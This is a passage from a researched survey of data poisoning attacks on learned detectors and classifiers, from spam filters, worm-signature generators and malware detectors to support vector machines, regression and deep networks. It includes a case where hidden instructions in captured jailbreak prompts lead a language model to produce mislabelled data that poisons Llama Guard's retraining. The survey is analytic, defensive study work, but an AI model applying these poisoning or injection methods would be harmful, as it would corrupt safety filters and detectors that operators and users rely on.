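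The 1% figure needs more caution because it is a share of messages, and each attack message contains most of a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 204 attack messages, or 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original dataset, and the Aspell attack 7 times as many. Attack messages therefore made up over 85% of the tokens, and at 1% of messages they would still make up roughly three quarters. The filter is vulnerable because it counts how many messages contain each word, so one attack message adds one to the spam count of 90,000 words.

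Capping the length of training messages would force an attacker to send many more of them. If the attacker had to split the Usenet list across ten shorter messages, each word would appear in only a tenth of them, so reaching the same word counts would take about ten times as many messages. Nelson and colleagues suggest that an attacker could adapt to checks on message size or word frequencies, but they chose not to test this in their experiments.

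### Blocking one expected message

An attacker who knows roughly what a message will contain needs far less text to get it blocked. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival company, its products and its employees. After the filter is retrained on these messages, the bid looks like spam to it. Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. It requires no knowledge of the victim's other mail and doesn't affect most other messages.

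One experiment used 20 legitimate messages as targets and simulated an attacker who correctly guessed each token in a target with a fixed probability. The attacker added 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000. (The paper describing it puts this at 16% of the training messages, but 300 is 6% of 5,000.) An attacker who guessed 30% of the tokens changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

Barreno and colleagues ran 35 focused attacks with only 1% of messages poisoned, in inboxes of about 1,000:

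| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Target labelled ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0.0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 14% | 86% |

If the attacker guesses half the words in the target message, that is usually enough to take it out of the ham category, but reliably sending it to the spam folder requires nearly all of them. A partial guess works this well because the spam scores of the words in the attack rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly. In the worked example above, the score of a word found in 20 ham messages and 1 spam message rises from 0.048 to 0.83 if the attacker includes it, and falls to 0.047 if not.

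The attacker's best targets are therefore predictable messages, such as bids that follow a standard template. Since the attack affects mail that hasn't arrived yet, tests on existing mail may not reveal it. Nelson and colleagues propose a defence that rejects training messages that reduce accuracy. It caught every dictionary message but, for the same reason, missed most focused ones.

### Teaching a worm detector the wrong pattern

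Systems that automatically write rules for blocking computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have the same weakness. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Chung and Mok on one such system, Autograph, which looks for machines that scan the network as an infected machine would and derives blocking rules from patterns in their traffic. The attacker's machine scans the network to attract suspicion, then sends traffic that imitates legitimate requests to a chosen service. Autograph writes a rule that blocks those requests, which cuts off the service's real users. As with the spam, the system correctly flags the sender but uses the wrong features of its traffic to identify an attack.

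Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, attacked a more sophisticated system, Polygraph. It deals with polymorphic worms, which change most of their bytes in every copy but have to keep a few fixed ones in order to break into a machine. Polygraph compares a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of innocent traffic and looks for strings of bytes that distinguish the two. One of its three methods, the Bayes signature, gives each string $t$ a score

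$$\lambda_t=\log\frac{p(t\mid\text{suspicious})}{p(t\mid\text{innocent})}$$

and blocks any connection whose strings add up to more than a threshold.

In the attack, each copy of the worm travels with a harmless decoy, sent to the same machine at about the same time, so the decoy enters the suspicious pool too. The decoy contains overlapping fragments of text that appears in 5% to 20% of normal web requests, such as "Firefox/0.10.1", a browser version. A single occurrence of that text in an innocent request matches several fragments, and each match adds to the request's score, so the innocent request can score higher than the worm.

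Perdisci and colleagues tested this with ten worm copies and ten decoys, so half the suspicious pool was poisoned. The highest threshold that still caught every copy of the worm also blocked 11.74% of about 100,000 legitimate web requests. At any higher threshold, the signature missed all the worms, so the attacker would gain whether the operator blocked legitimate traffic or let the worm through.

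Polygraph's other two methods look for strings that suspicious connections share. The decoys made these methods produce signatures that matched particular worm copies but missed later ones. The full attack had to defeat all three methods at once. In one series of 45 runs, it succeeded 44.4% of the time with one decoy per worm and 62.2% with two. In another series of 20 runs, the rates were 20% and 85%. Perdisci and colleagues ran these tests on their own version of Polygraph because its developers hadn't released the software.

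A poisoning rate of 50% is easier to reach than a comparison with the 1% for SpamBayes suggests, because it is a share of a small pool that consists mostly of the attacker's own traffic. Polygraph's developers had reported that the system tolerated at least 80% noise in that pool, but their figure was for accidental noise, and it poorly predicted how much deliberately chosen noise the system could withstand.

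### When the induced error is a missed attack

Some detectors learn only what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Poisoning tends to push these the other way. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied detectors for plants whose pumps and valves respond to sensor readings. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of readings and tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar patterns well and strange ones badly. If $y_k$ is the set of readings at moment $k$ and $\hat y_k$ its reconstruction, the detector raises an alarm when

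$$\min_{k}\,\lVert \hat y_k-y_k\rVert_\infty>\tau .$$

The double bars denote the largest error on any signal at that moment, and the minimum is over a short window of time. The alarm therefore goes off only if the largest error exceeds the threshold $\tau$ at every moment in the window, so a brief spike doesn't trigger it.

An attacker who controls a water-level sensor might try to make a tank overflow by reporting a low level when the tank is full. A detector trained on clean data would flag the false readings. But if the operator regularly retrains the detector on recent data that raised no alarm, the attacker can shift the readings gradually, keeping each step small enough to pass, until the detector classifies the final attack as normal. The attacker also has to avoid causing false alarms on genuine readings, which would alert the operator.

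Kravchik and colleagues report that their methods worked on both synthetic and real industrial data, but they gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, including its learned parameters and when it retrains. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier study of the same kind of detector, found that poisoning could hide only a small set of attack types and magnitudes, and concluded that these detectors may be more robust than malware or image classifiers.

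The industrial detector is retrained only on unremarkable data, which may partly explain why poisoning makes it miss attacks rather than flag normal readings. An attacker can gradually widen the range of behaviour it accepts, but has no obvious way to add normal readings labelled as attacks. A spam filter, by contrast, learns from examples of spam, which anyone can contribute. A network detector that retrains on accepted traffic should behave more like the industrial detector, while a system such as Autograph, which learns from suspicious traffic, should behave more like the spam filter.

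### Newer malware and chatbot filters

The SpamBayes percentages are a weak guide to how a modern mail service would fare. SpamBayes judged messages by their tokens alone, and Nelson and colleagues note that even in 2008 another popular filter, SpamAssassin, used such a learner as only one part of its filtering. Other kinds of evidence should make it harder for an attacker to get a message blocked by poisoning what the filter learns about its words, though their experiments can't show how much harder. More recent experiments on malware detectors and chatbot filters show that the underlying problem also affects systems that don't rely on word counts.

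Developers of malware detectors often take their training labels from antivirus programs, sometimes through services that combine results from many of them. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works because an antivirus program may flag a file for one short sequence of bytes, while a learned detector uses broader properties of the whole file. An attacker can add a suspicious sequence to a harmless program, let antivirus programs label the altered copy as malware, and leave it for developers to collect as training data. The copy is almost identical to the original in the properties the learned detector uses, so a detector trained to treat the copy as malware also flags the original.

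Yang and colleagues call this defamation, because the victim is the company whose software the detector blocks. They also ran the attack in reverse, to make malware pass as harmless. They tested eight detectors on 60 target programs, half harmless and half malicious, using labels from 13 antivirus engines. For each target, poisoned samples made up 0.06% of the training set. The poisoned detectors misclassified 92.08% of the targets on average. This figure covers both directions, so it isn't a false-positive rate. The detectors' F1 score, a common measure that combines false alarms and missed malware, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points on average.

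This attack resembles the focused attack on SpamBayes more than the dictionary attack. The low poisoning rate is enough to misclassify one chosen program, but an attacker who wanted to block thousands of programs would need far more poison. Unlike the attack messages sent to SpamBayes, which are spam, the altered program is harmless and its label is wrong, even though an uncompromised antivirus program assigned it.

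Other malware studies examine only the opposite error, missed malware, which malware writers have reason to prefer. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews an attack in which a 15% poisoning rate made a simple malware detector miss over 80% of selected malware, with little effect on harmless software.

Chatbot operators also use filters to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. New jailbreaks appear constantly, so some operators retrain the filter whenever they catch one. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a retraining method in which a language model writes variations on the captured prompt and the filter then trains on these as examples of unsafe requests. The researchers hid instructions in the captured prompts that made the language model write harmless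 questions instead, and the filter learned to treat those questions as unsafe.

Researchers tested this attack on Llama Guard 4, a safety filter from Meta, by retraining it on 6,000 examples. Poisoning 1% of them required 18 captured prompts, because a language model turned each prompt into about three examples. When the poisoned examples used harmless questions about professional law, the retrained filter blocked 98% of ordinary questions on that subject. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked an average of 77.8% of ordinary questions, compared with 4.7% for subjects the attacker had not chosen. When the poisoned examples used multiple-choice questions, it blocked every multiple-choice question in the test. Filters retrained without poisoned data blocked almost none.

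Llama Guard, a neural network with 12 billion parameters, learned the same kind of false association as SpamBayes, though it doesn't work by counting words. To make the filter block questions that mention ChatGPT, Huang and colleagues took the poisoned questions from the same collection of conversations as the safe training examples. The name was then almost the only difference between the "unsafe" questions and the safe ones, so the filter learned to treat it as a sign of unsafe content. When they took the poisoned questions from another source, the filter also blocked many more questions about a rival chatbot, Claude.

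The attack's effect on questions in general is less clear. The main text of *Rapid Poison* gives a false-positive rate of up to 88% with 1% of examples poisoned, while a figure caption gives 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned. The attack also depends on the language model following the hidden instructions. When Huang and colleagues used a model trained to ignore such instructions, the false-positive rate on law questions fell from 98% to zero. They expect that an attacker who adapted the instructions to that model would do better, but they tested only fixed, handwritten ones.

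## How much damage can a few percent of bad data do to a simple classifier?

A simple classifier might sort examples by a single number. It averages the training examples in each class, puts a threshold midway between the two averages, and assigns anything below the threshold to class A and anything above it to class B. Suppose each class has 100 training examples, class A averages 0, class B averages 10, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The threshold is then 5, and about 0.6% of each class falls on the wrong side.

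An attacker adds five examples labelled A, so 2.4% of the training examples are poisoned. If all five lie at 200, the average of class A rises to 1,000/105, or about 9.5. The threshold moves to about 9.8, and the classifier misclassifies about 45% of class B. If the five lie at 20, the threshold moves only to about 5.5, and the classifier misclassifies about 1% of class B. The attacker would need 91 examples at 20 to do as much harm as five at 200.

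A poisoning rate is therefore little help in predicting damage unless we also know where the poisoned examples can be placed. If there is no limit, a single point at 1,000 is enough to make the classifier miss 49% of class B. Most real systems impose some limit, such as the minimum and maximum brightness of a pixel. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes did so much damage with 1% of messages because nothing limited how many words a message could contain.

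### A limit that applies to every learner

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much bad data any learning method could withstand. In their model, the attacker gets to replace each training example with probability $\eta$, and can replace it with anything. The developer wants a classifier whose error on clean inputs is below $\varepsilon$, whatever the distribution of those inputs. Kearns and Li proved that, for all but trivial classification problems, no learner can guarantee this unless

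$$\eta<\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}.$$

A developer who wants an error rate below 10% can thus tolerate less than 9.1% malicious examples. A survey, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), gives the limit as $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$, or 16.7% here. This weaker limit is compatible with the first, since a learner that must fail above 9.1% also fails above 16.7%. The original paper gives the stricter limit, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) proves it again in a simpler setting.

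The proof constructs two cases that the learner can't tell apart. Suppose a newsletter makes up 10% of a company's mail, and the filter can learn only from labels whether it is spam. The training set has 1,100 messages, 100 of them from the attacker. The 1,000 clean messages include about 100 copies of the newsletter with the correct label, so the attacker submits 100 more with the opposite label. The training set would look the same if the truth were reversed, so the filter has to guess, and a wrong guess means an error rate of 10%. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does more data, because the number of poisoned messages grows in proportion.

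Rearranging the formula shows that no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\eta/(1-\eta)$, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. With three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, that limit is 3%.

This limit comes from the information in the data, so it applies to every learner. It is the lowest error any method can guarantee on the least favourable problem, and a particular learner may do far worse. In the threshold example, the limit is 5/200, or 2.5%, but the five points at 200 raise the overall error to about 23%. They would have no influence on a classifier that chose the threshold with the fewest training mistakes, because they would count as five mistakes wherever the threshold sat between the classes. Kearns and Li proved that, with enough data, a learner that comes close to minimising mistakes keeps its error below $\varepsilon$ as long as $\eta<\varepsilon/4$. But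 finding the rule with the fewest mistakes can take an impractically long time. Most practical learners minimise a smoother penalty instead, and many such penalties give a distant point more weight than a near one.

### Flipping labels

Random label flips are much less harmful. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate $e$, and someone flips each training label with probability $\eta$. The classifier will disagree with a training label if it is wrong and the label is intact, or if it is right and the label is flipped. The share of disagreements is

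$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)e.$$

As long as the fraction of labels flipped, $\eta$, is below one half, a classifier with a lower true error is still expected to disagree with fewer training labels. The flips only narrow the gaps between good and bad classifiers, so the developer needs more examples to tell them apart. In the bounds that Diochnos presents, the number of examples needed grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, so flipping 20% of labels multiplies it by about 2.8.

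The label-flipping experiments in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* are fairly consistent with this. They tested poisoning rates of 5% and 10% as well as the 20% in the earlier table. Logistic regression on MNIST lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy at 5% and 4.15 at 10%. The linear support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST lost 5.15 points at 5% and not much more at the higher rates. The attacker needed only the ability to change labels, with no knowledge of the model or the other data. The models probably lost any accuracy at all because 8,000 images is not many for models with 784 inputs, and because these models don't minimise mistakes directly.

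An attacker who can choose which labels to flip does more damage. Diochnos gives an example in which the learner sorts inputs into groups and assigns each group the majority label of its training examples. The attacker picks groups that together hold slightly more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the data and flips just over half the labels in each, so the learner mislabels every one of those groups. If a training set of 1,000 examples includes a group of 100, flipping 51 labels in that group would produce an error rate of 10%. This takes about half as many bad examples as the newsletter attack, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one.

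The attacker's power comes from choosing which examples to corrupt. Diochnos also presents a theorem by Sloan about an attacker who can flip only randomly selected labels and may leave any of them unchanged. A learner that minimises mistakes needs no more data against this attacker than against random flips, because every label the attacker leaves unchanged is evidence for the correct classifier.

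The most damaging label flips are harder to find for a real model than for a majority vote. Xiao and Eckert treated the search as an optimisation problem and devised an algorithm for support vector machines, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017).

### Moving a single point to mislead a support vector machine

A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible between them, while penalizing examples that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Those examples and the ones on the edge of the margin are called support vectors. Only they determine where the boundary goes, so a small change to any other example doesn't move the boundary.

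In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) asked where an attacker should put one extra training example to do the most harm. They copied a real example, gave it the wrong label, and gradually changed its features to increase the model's loss on a separate validation set.

This is the two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem from earlier, because the harm depends on the parameters that retraining produces. Retraining the model for every possible version of the poisoned point isn't feasible, because there are far too many ways to set the 784 pixels of an image.

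Calculus offers a shortcut. Let $x_c$ be the position of the poisoned point, $L$ the training loss and $\theta^*$ the parameters that minimise it. If the loss is smooth, its slope at the minimum is zero, so $\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,x_c)=0$. When the attacker moves $x_c$ slightly, retraining must shift $\theta^*$ so that the slope is zero again. This gives the rate at which the parameters respond to the poison:

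$$\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial x_c}=-\big[\nabla^2_\theta L\big]^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_c}\nabla_\theta L .$$

If $W$ is the loss on the validation set, the chain rule then gives the direction in which to move the point:

$$\nabla_{x_c}W=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta^*}{\partial x_c}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta W .$$

The attacker takes a small step in that direction, retrains, and repeats until the loss stops rising. In the threshold example, moving all five poisoned points up by one unit always raises the threshold by 5/210, or about 0.024, so moving them from 20 to 200 raises it by 4.3, from 5.5 to 9.8.

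Biggio and colleagues derived the response of a support vector machine from the conditions its optimal solution must satisfy. The prediction holds only while the same examples remain support vectors, so the steps must be small. The method is also a local search, so it climbs to a nearby peak in the loss and may miss a higher one.

"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" tests its attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0), with 100 training images per pair. In the runs shown, one poisoned image, about 1% of the training examples, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts with a wrongly labelled digit and alters it to increase the classifier's error. The digit did much less damage before it was altered. The alterations straightened the bottom of the 7 so that it looked more like a 1, and made the 9 rounder, like an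 8.

The error rose steadily as Biggio and colleagues added more poisoned images, even though they optimised the images one at a time and not jointly. The results varied a good deal between runs, which they attribute to the small training and validation sets. Although one image in 101 is a small share, there were only 100 others, so the experiment does not show that one image could do similar damage to a model trained on 10,000.

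The attacker in this experiment knew the learning algorithm and all the training data, and chose the poisoned image's label. Biggio and colleagues say that knowing the training data is generally unrealistic, and suggest that a real attacker could use similar data instead. They consider the need to control the label an important practical limitation. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), notes that classifiers retrained on data collected during use are especially vulnerable if people label little or none of it.

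The position of the poisoned point also mattered here. In a support vector machine with a straight boundary, the training method caps the weight of each example, but an example's influence also grows with the size of its features. The attacker could therefore increase the damage indefinitely by moving the point further out, so Biggio and colleagues had to stop the search when the point got too far from the real data.

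### Regression: when the poison can take any value

A regression model predicts a number, such as a house price or a dose of medicine. Linear regression fits a weighted sum of the inputs by minimising the mean squared error,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2,$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the prediction and $y_i$ the true value. Because the penalty is squared, a training example pulls on the fit in proportion to its distance from the prediction. The class averages in the threshold example behave the same way, since an average is the number that minimises the squared distance to the data.

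In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues adapted the gradient attack to regression. Earlier attacks on classifiers fixed the label of a poisoned example and optimised only its features. In regression, the attacker can also adjust the value the model is trained to predict for that example, and the researchers found that optimising both together made the attack much stronger. They scaled all features and values to lie between 0 and 1 and kept the poison within that range.

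Researchers tested a poisoning attack on four kinds of linear regression, using data about health care, loans and house prices. In their headline comparisons, the poisoned model's mean squared error was 155.7 times that of an unpoisoned model and 6.83 times that of a model poisoned by an earlier method. Because the error is squared, a factor of 155.7 means a typical prediction was about 12.5 times further off.

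In a case study on the blood thinner warfarin, a poisoned model changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients, by an average of 93%. For a tenth of those patients, the change was 359%. These figures may reflect a poisoning rate of more than a few percent. Jagielski and colleagues note that research in this field rarely goes above 20%, a limit that allows far more poisoned data than the 1% to 3% used in the classifier experiments.

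The strongest version of the attack is white-box and assumes that the attacker knows even the trained parameters. The researchers also designed a statistical attack that draws poisoned examples from general properties of the data, without optimisation. It runs much faster and needs little information about the model, but is generally less effective.

### Poison that passes an outlier filter

A developer could discard training examples that look unusual. In the threshold example, even a crude filter would remove the five points at 200. An attacker limited to values within three standard deviations of class A's average could move the threshold by only about 0.14.

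Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, developed three attacks designed to get past filters that remove suspicious training data. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error on the Enron spam dataset from 3% to 24%, and the error in classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative from 12% to 29%. They evaded a range of common filters that stopped many older attacks, including filters that look for examples far from their neighbours or examples the model fits badly. To design such poison, an attacker needs at least a rough idea of which filters the developer uses.

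Poisoned data is hard to filter out partly because small deviations add up across the thousands of features in an email or film review. With 10,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 2, an ordinary example lies about $2\sqrt{10{,}000}=200$ from the average of its class. A filter that removed everything beyond that distance would discard about half the clean data. But an attacker can place a poisoned example 200 away along the direction that separates the two classes, and it will look no more distant than the rest. A filter that measured distance along that direction would catch this example, so the attacker would have to spread the poison more carefully.

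### Why some datasets resist

The damage from a given amount of poison varies enormously between datasets. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four of the best available attacks on several standard datasets and kept the worst result for each. The attacker knew the clean data, the learning algorithm and its loss function, and the developer used no defence. The number of poisoned examples was 3% of the number of clean ones. These are the results for a linear support vector machine:

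| Dataset | Error before | Error after | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room for poison |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, 6 against 9 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (personal records) | 21.5% | 24.7% | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 4.3% | 10.9% | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 8.7% | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam) | 2.9% | 34.8% | 1.18 | 0.01 |
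| Enron, without borderline examples | 0.2% | 33.3% | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Separation is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in the direction the clean model uses to tell them apart. Spread is the standard deviation within the classes in that direction, and room is the length of the range where a poisoned example can lie. In the threshold example, separation is 10 and spread is 2, so separation divided by spread is 5. If poison can lie anywhere from −20 to 20, separation divided by room is 0.25, about the same as for the easier pairs of digits. If it can lie anywhere from −200 to 200, the ratio is 0.025, which is closer to Enron's.

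If the classes are far apart, the attacker has to move the boundary a long way before it reaches many examples. If the examples within each class are spread out, more of them lie near the boundary, so a small shift causes more errors. With a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, the five points at 20 would add about 2.3 percentage points to the error on class B, compared with 0.6. If the attacker can place poisoned examples farther from the real data, each one moves the boundary more.

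Suya and colleagues also proved a bound that shows why the room matters. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned model's total loss cannot exceed what the clean model would have on the same data. For the support vector machine's loss, which is never smaller than the error rate, it follows that

$$\text{error after poisoning}\;\le\; L_{\text{clean}}+\rho\,\ell_{\max},$$

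where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean model's average loss on clean data, $\rho$ is the number of poisoned examples per clean example, and $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest penalty that a permitted poisoned example can inflict on the clean model. Suppose $L_{\text{clean}}$ is 0.02 and $\rho$ is 0.03. If $\ell_{\max}$ is 3, the error after poisoning is at most 11%. If it is 40, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A low bound proves that a dataset is resistant, but a high one doesn't prove that it is vulnerable.

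For an idealised case with one feature and two equally common bell-shaped classes, Suya and colleagues derived the best possible attack exactly. It puts all the poison, wrongly labelled, at the two ends of the permitted range. This usually moves the boundary, but strong enough poison reverses the classifier, so that the model assigns low values to the class that actually has high ones. The threshold classifier can also reverse. With five poisoned points at 200, its overall error is about 23%. With them at 215, class A's average passes class B's, the two sides swap labels, and the error jumps to about 74%.

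A model's accuracy before an attack is a poor guide to its resistance. The Adult model was wrong more than a fifth of the time, but poisoning raised its error by only 3.2 percentage points. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron messages closest to the boundary, the clean error fell to 0.2%, yet the poisoned model's error was almost as high as it had been without the removal. The room doesn't explain everything either. When they applied two standard filters to Enron, separation divided by room rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but the attacks still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%.

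The researchers call the pattern in the table only a correlation, but they suspect a causal link because the mathematics also suggests one, and because vulnerability changed gradually when they varied one property at a time on the digits 1 and 7. The evidence comes from a handful of datasets, two of which are versions of Enron. It also depends on the attacks available, although the four attacks mostly performed similarly.

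Kearns and Li's limit for this amount of poison is 3%, close to the 2.4 to 3.2 point rise in error on the three most resistant datasets. On Enron, the error rose by more than ten times as much.

### Attacks built on a substitute model

Most of the figures above are for an attacker who knows the training data. A real attacker would more often have only similar data, and would have to design the poison using a substitute model trained on that data.

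Data similar to the training set may be good enough for an attacker, but a wrong guess about the learning method or the filter can make the attack useless. In the threshold example, someone with 100 other examples of class A could estimate its average to within about 0.2, and would still put the poison at 200 and do the same harm. But if the developer used each class's median (its middle value) instead of its average, the same five points would move the threshold only from 5 to about 5.1.

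In the attack on regression that Jagielski and colleagues call black-box, the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but has to estimate the model's parameters from a substitute dataset. By the definitions used earlier, this is a grey-box attack. It tests whether poison designed using one sample of data works on a model trained on another, but not whether it works across learning methods.

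Xu and colleagues write that targeted poisoning attacks, mostly on neural networks, suffer a "severe performance drop" when they use substitute models. A targeted attack has to change the answer on one chosen input, so it relies on fine details of the model that a substitute may not share. An attack that aims only to raise a linear model's overall error can rely on coarser facts, such as where the classes lie, so it should lose less effectiveness with a substitute. There are few direct measurements for such attacks, but the dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed only a list of common words, which shows that a broad attack can sometimes work without a substitute model.

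## Are deep neural networks harder to degrade?

When an attacker adds a few percent of poisoned examples to clean data, deep neural networks have generally lost less accuracy than the most vulnerable linear classifiers, though recent attacks do several times as much damage as earlier ones. A network trained only on altered data can fail almost completely, even if the alterations are invisible to people. Papers often call both situations availability poisoning, but the attackers are different in each.

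In the first situation, the attacker adds poisoned samples $D_p$ to a clean training set $D$, and the developer trains on both. A stranger can do this by posting images on the web or sending messages to a filter. In the second, the attacker slightly changes all or nearly all of the training examples, so the developer trains on $D_p$ alone. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider the second less realistic as an attack, because the attacker would have to break into the developer's database.

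### Adding a few percent of poison

Most earlier attacks optimised poisoned images one at a time, which is slow because of the two-level problem described above. Lu and colleagues instead trained a second neural network to generate all the poisoned images together. The generator takes a real image and its label, then alters the image but keeps the label.

The attacker first trains the generator to reproduce images unchanged, so that its output starts out looking normal. The attacker then trains a copy of the developer's classifier a little further on the clean and poisoned images, adjusts the generator to raise the classifier's loss on separate validation images, and repeats these two steps. Each adjustment to the generator accounts for how the change will affect the classifier's parameters. Finally, the researchers trained a fresh classifier on all the data and measured its accuracy.

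A new attack added three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, so 2.9% of the training examples were poisoned. It lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network on MNIST by 1.11 percentage points, and that of ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 by 5.54 points. Older methods did less damage in the same tests. Flipping labels at the same rate lowered the two networks' accuracy by 0.01 and 0.16 points, respectively. An older gradient attack lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by 0.09 points and took 2,153 hours, compared with 75 hours for the new attack.

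The same researchers published a stronger attack a year later in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). They had observed that editing a network's parameters directly does far more harm than poisoning its data. The 2022 poison shifted the parameters of the MNIST convolutional network by 74% of their original size and lowered accuracy by 1.11 points, while a direct edit limited to 50% lowered it by 24.78 points. Much worse parameters were therefore within a similar distance, and the researchers asked whether training data could lead the network to them.

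Their attack, Gradient Canceling, begins with harmful parameters $\theta$ and works backwards to the data. Training settles where the slope of the loss, its gradient, is zero. If $g(D)$ is the average gradient on the clean data at $\theta$, $g(D_p)$ the average on the poison, and $\rho$ the number of poisoned examples per clean example, then the attacker needs

$$g(D)+\rho\,g(D_p)=0 .$$

The attack adjusts the poisoned images until this sum is as close to zero as possible. It doesn't have to retrain the model at each step, because the target parameters stay fixed.

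This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost under each attack. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The poisoning rates are shares of the whole training set, so 50% means one poisoned image for every clean one.

| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 2.9% | 2022 attack, 50% | Gradient Canceling, 2.9% | Gradient Canceling, 9.1% | Gradient Canceling, 50% |
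|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.79 | 8.97 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | 1.50 | 5.49 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | 1.11 | 4.76 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 17.21 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | 4.42 | 14.33 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 |

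At 2.9%, Gradient Canceling reduces ResNet-18 from about 95% accuracy to about 81%, a fall that users would notice.

The gap between logistic regression and the neural networks may be smaller than it looks in the table. For logistic regression, the researchers aimed at parameters that cause a 71-point drop when set directly. For the networks, they aimed at parameters that cause a drop of only 20 to 25 points, so even a perfect attack could not have caused a larger one.

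The figures also overstate the attack's strength, because the poisoned images could have pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues kept the pixels within that range on MNIST, the losses at 2.9% fell to 11.28 points for logistic regression, 3.25 for the three-layer network and 5.87 for the convolutional one.

### How much poison a harmful model requires

For some models, the equation above has a solution only if the attacker adds enough poisoned data. Lu and colleagues calculated the minimum amount for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns its score into a probability.

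Suppose the target parameters misclassify much of the clean data. Training on that data then tends to shrink the parameters, since a wrong answer costs less when the model is less confident in it. The poison has to push the other way, with examples that the target model classifies correctly. But the push from such an example is limited. It peaks at about 0.278 when the model is moderately confident and fades as confidence grows, so moving the example further out eventually weakens it. The attacker therefore needs

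$$\rho\;\ge\;\tau=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{\theta\cdot g(D)}{0.278}\Big),$$

where $\theta\cdot g(D)$ measures how strongly the clean data shrink the target parameters. If that value is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 0.36 poisoned examples per clean one, or 26% of the whole training set. Linear regression has no such minimum. Its squared penalty lets the push of a single example grow without limit, so any amount of poison can produce any target model if the attacker can place it far enough away.

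The researchers checked the threshold on an artificial dataset of 200 points, using targets that misclassify every point. Gradient Canceling cut accuracy from 100% to 0% once the amount of poison reached $\tau$.

For the neural networks in the table, $\tau$ ranged from 0.98 to 2.48, which means about as much poison as clean data or considerably more. Less poison can still do plenty of harm, because the threshold applies to reaching one exact set of parameters and an attacker can do damage by getting part of the way. The ResNet-18 target had a threshold of 1.29, yet Gradient Canceling did 63% of the target's damage with 0.03 poisoned images per clean one.

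An attacker may also need less poisoned data to reach an equally bad model. Halving all the parameters of a linear classifier makes it less confident but doesn't change its decisions. For the logistic regression target on MNIST, halving them lowered $\tau$ from 1.15 to 0.54 and raised the accuracy loss at a 2.9% poisoning rate from 22.97 to 44.11 points.

The theory is weaker for neural networks, where reaching the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. The values above come from the two-class formula, which the researchers used because it predicted their results better. The formula for the actual number of classes gives a minimum about 4 times lower on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 11 times lower on TinyImageNet.

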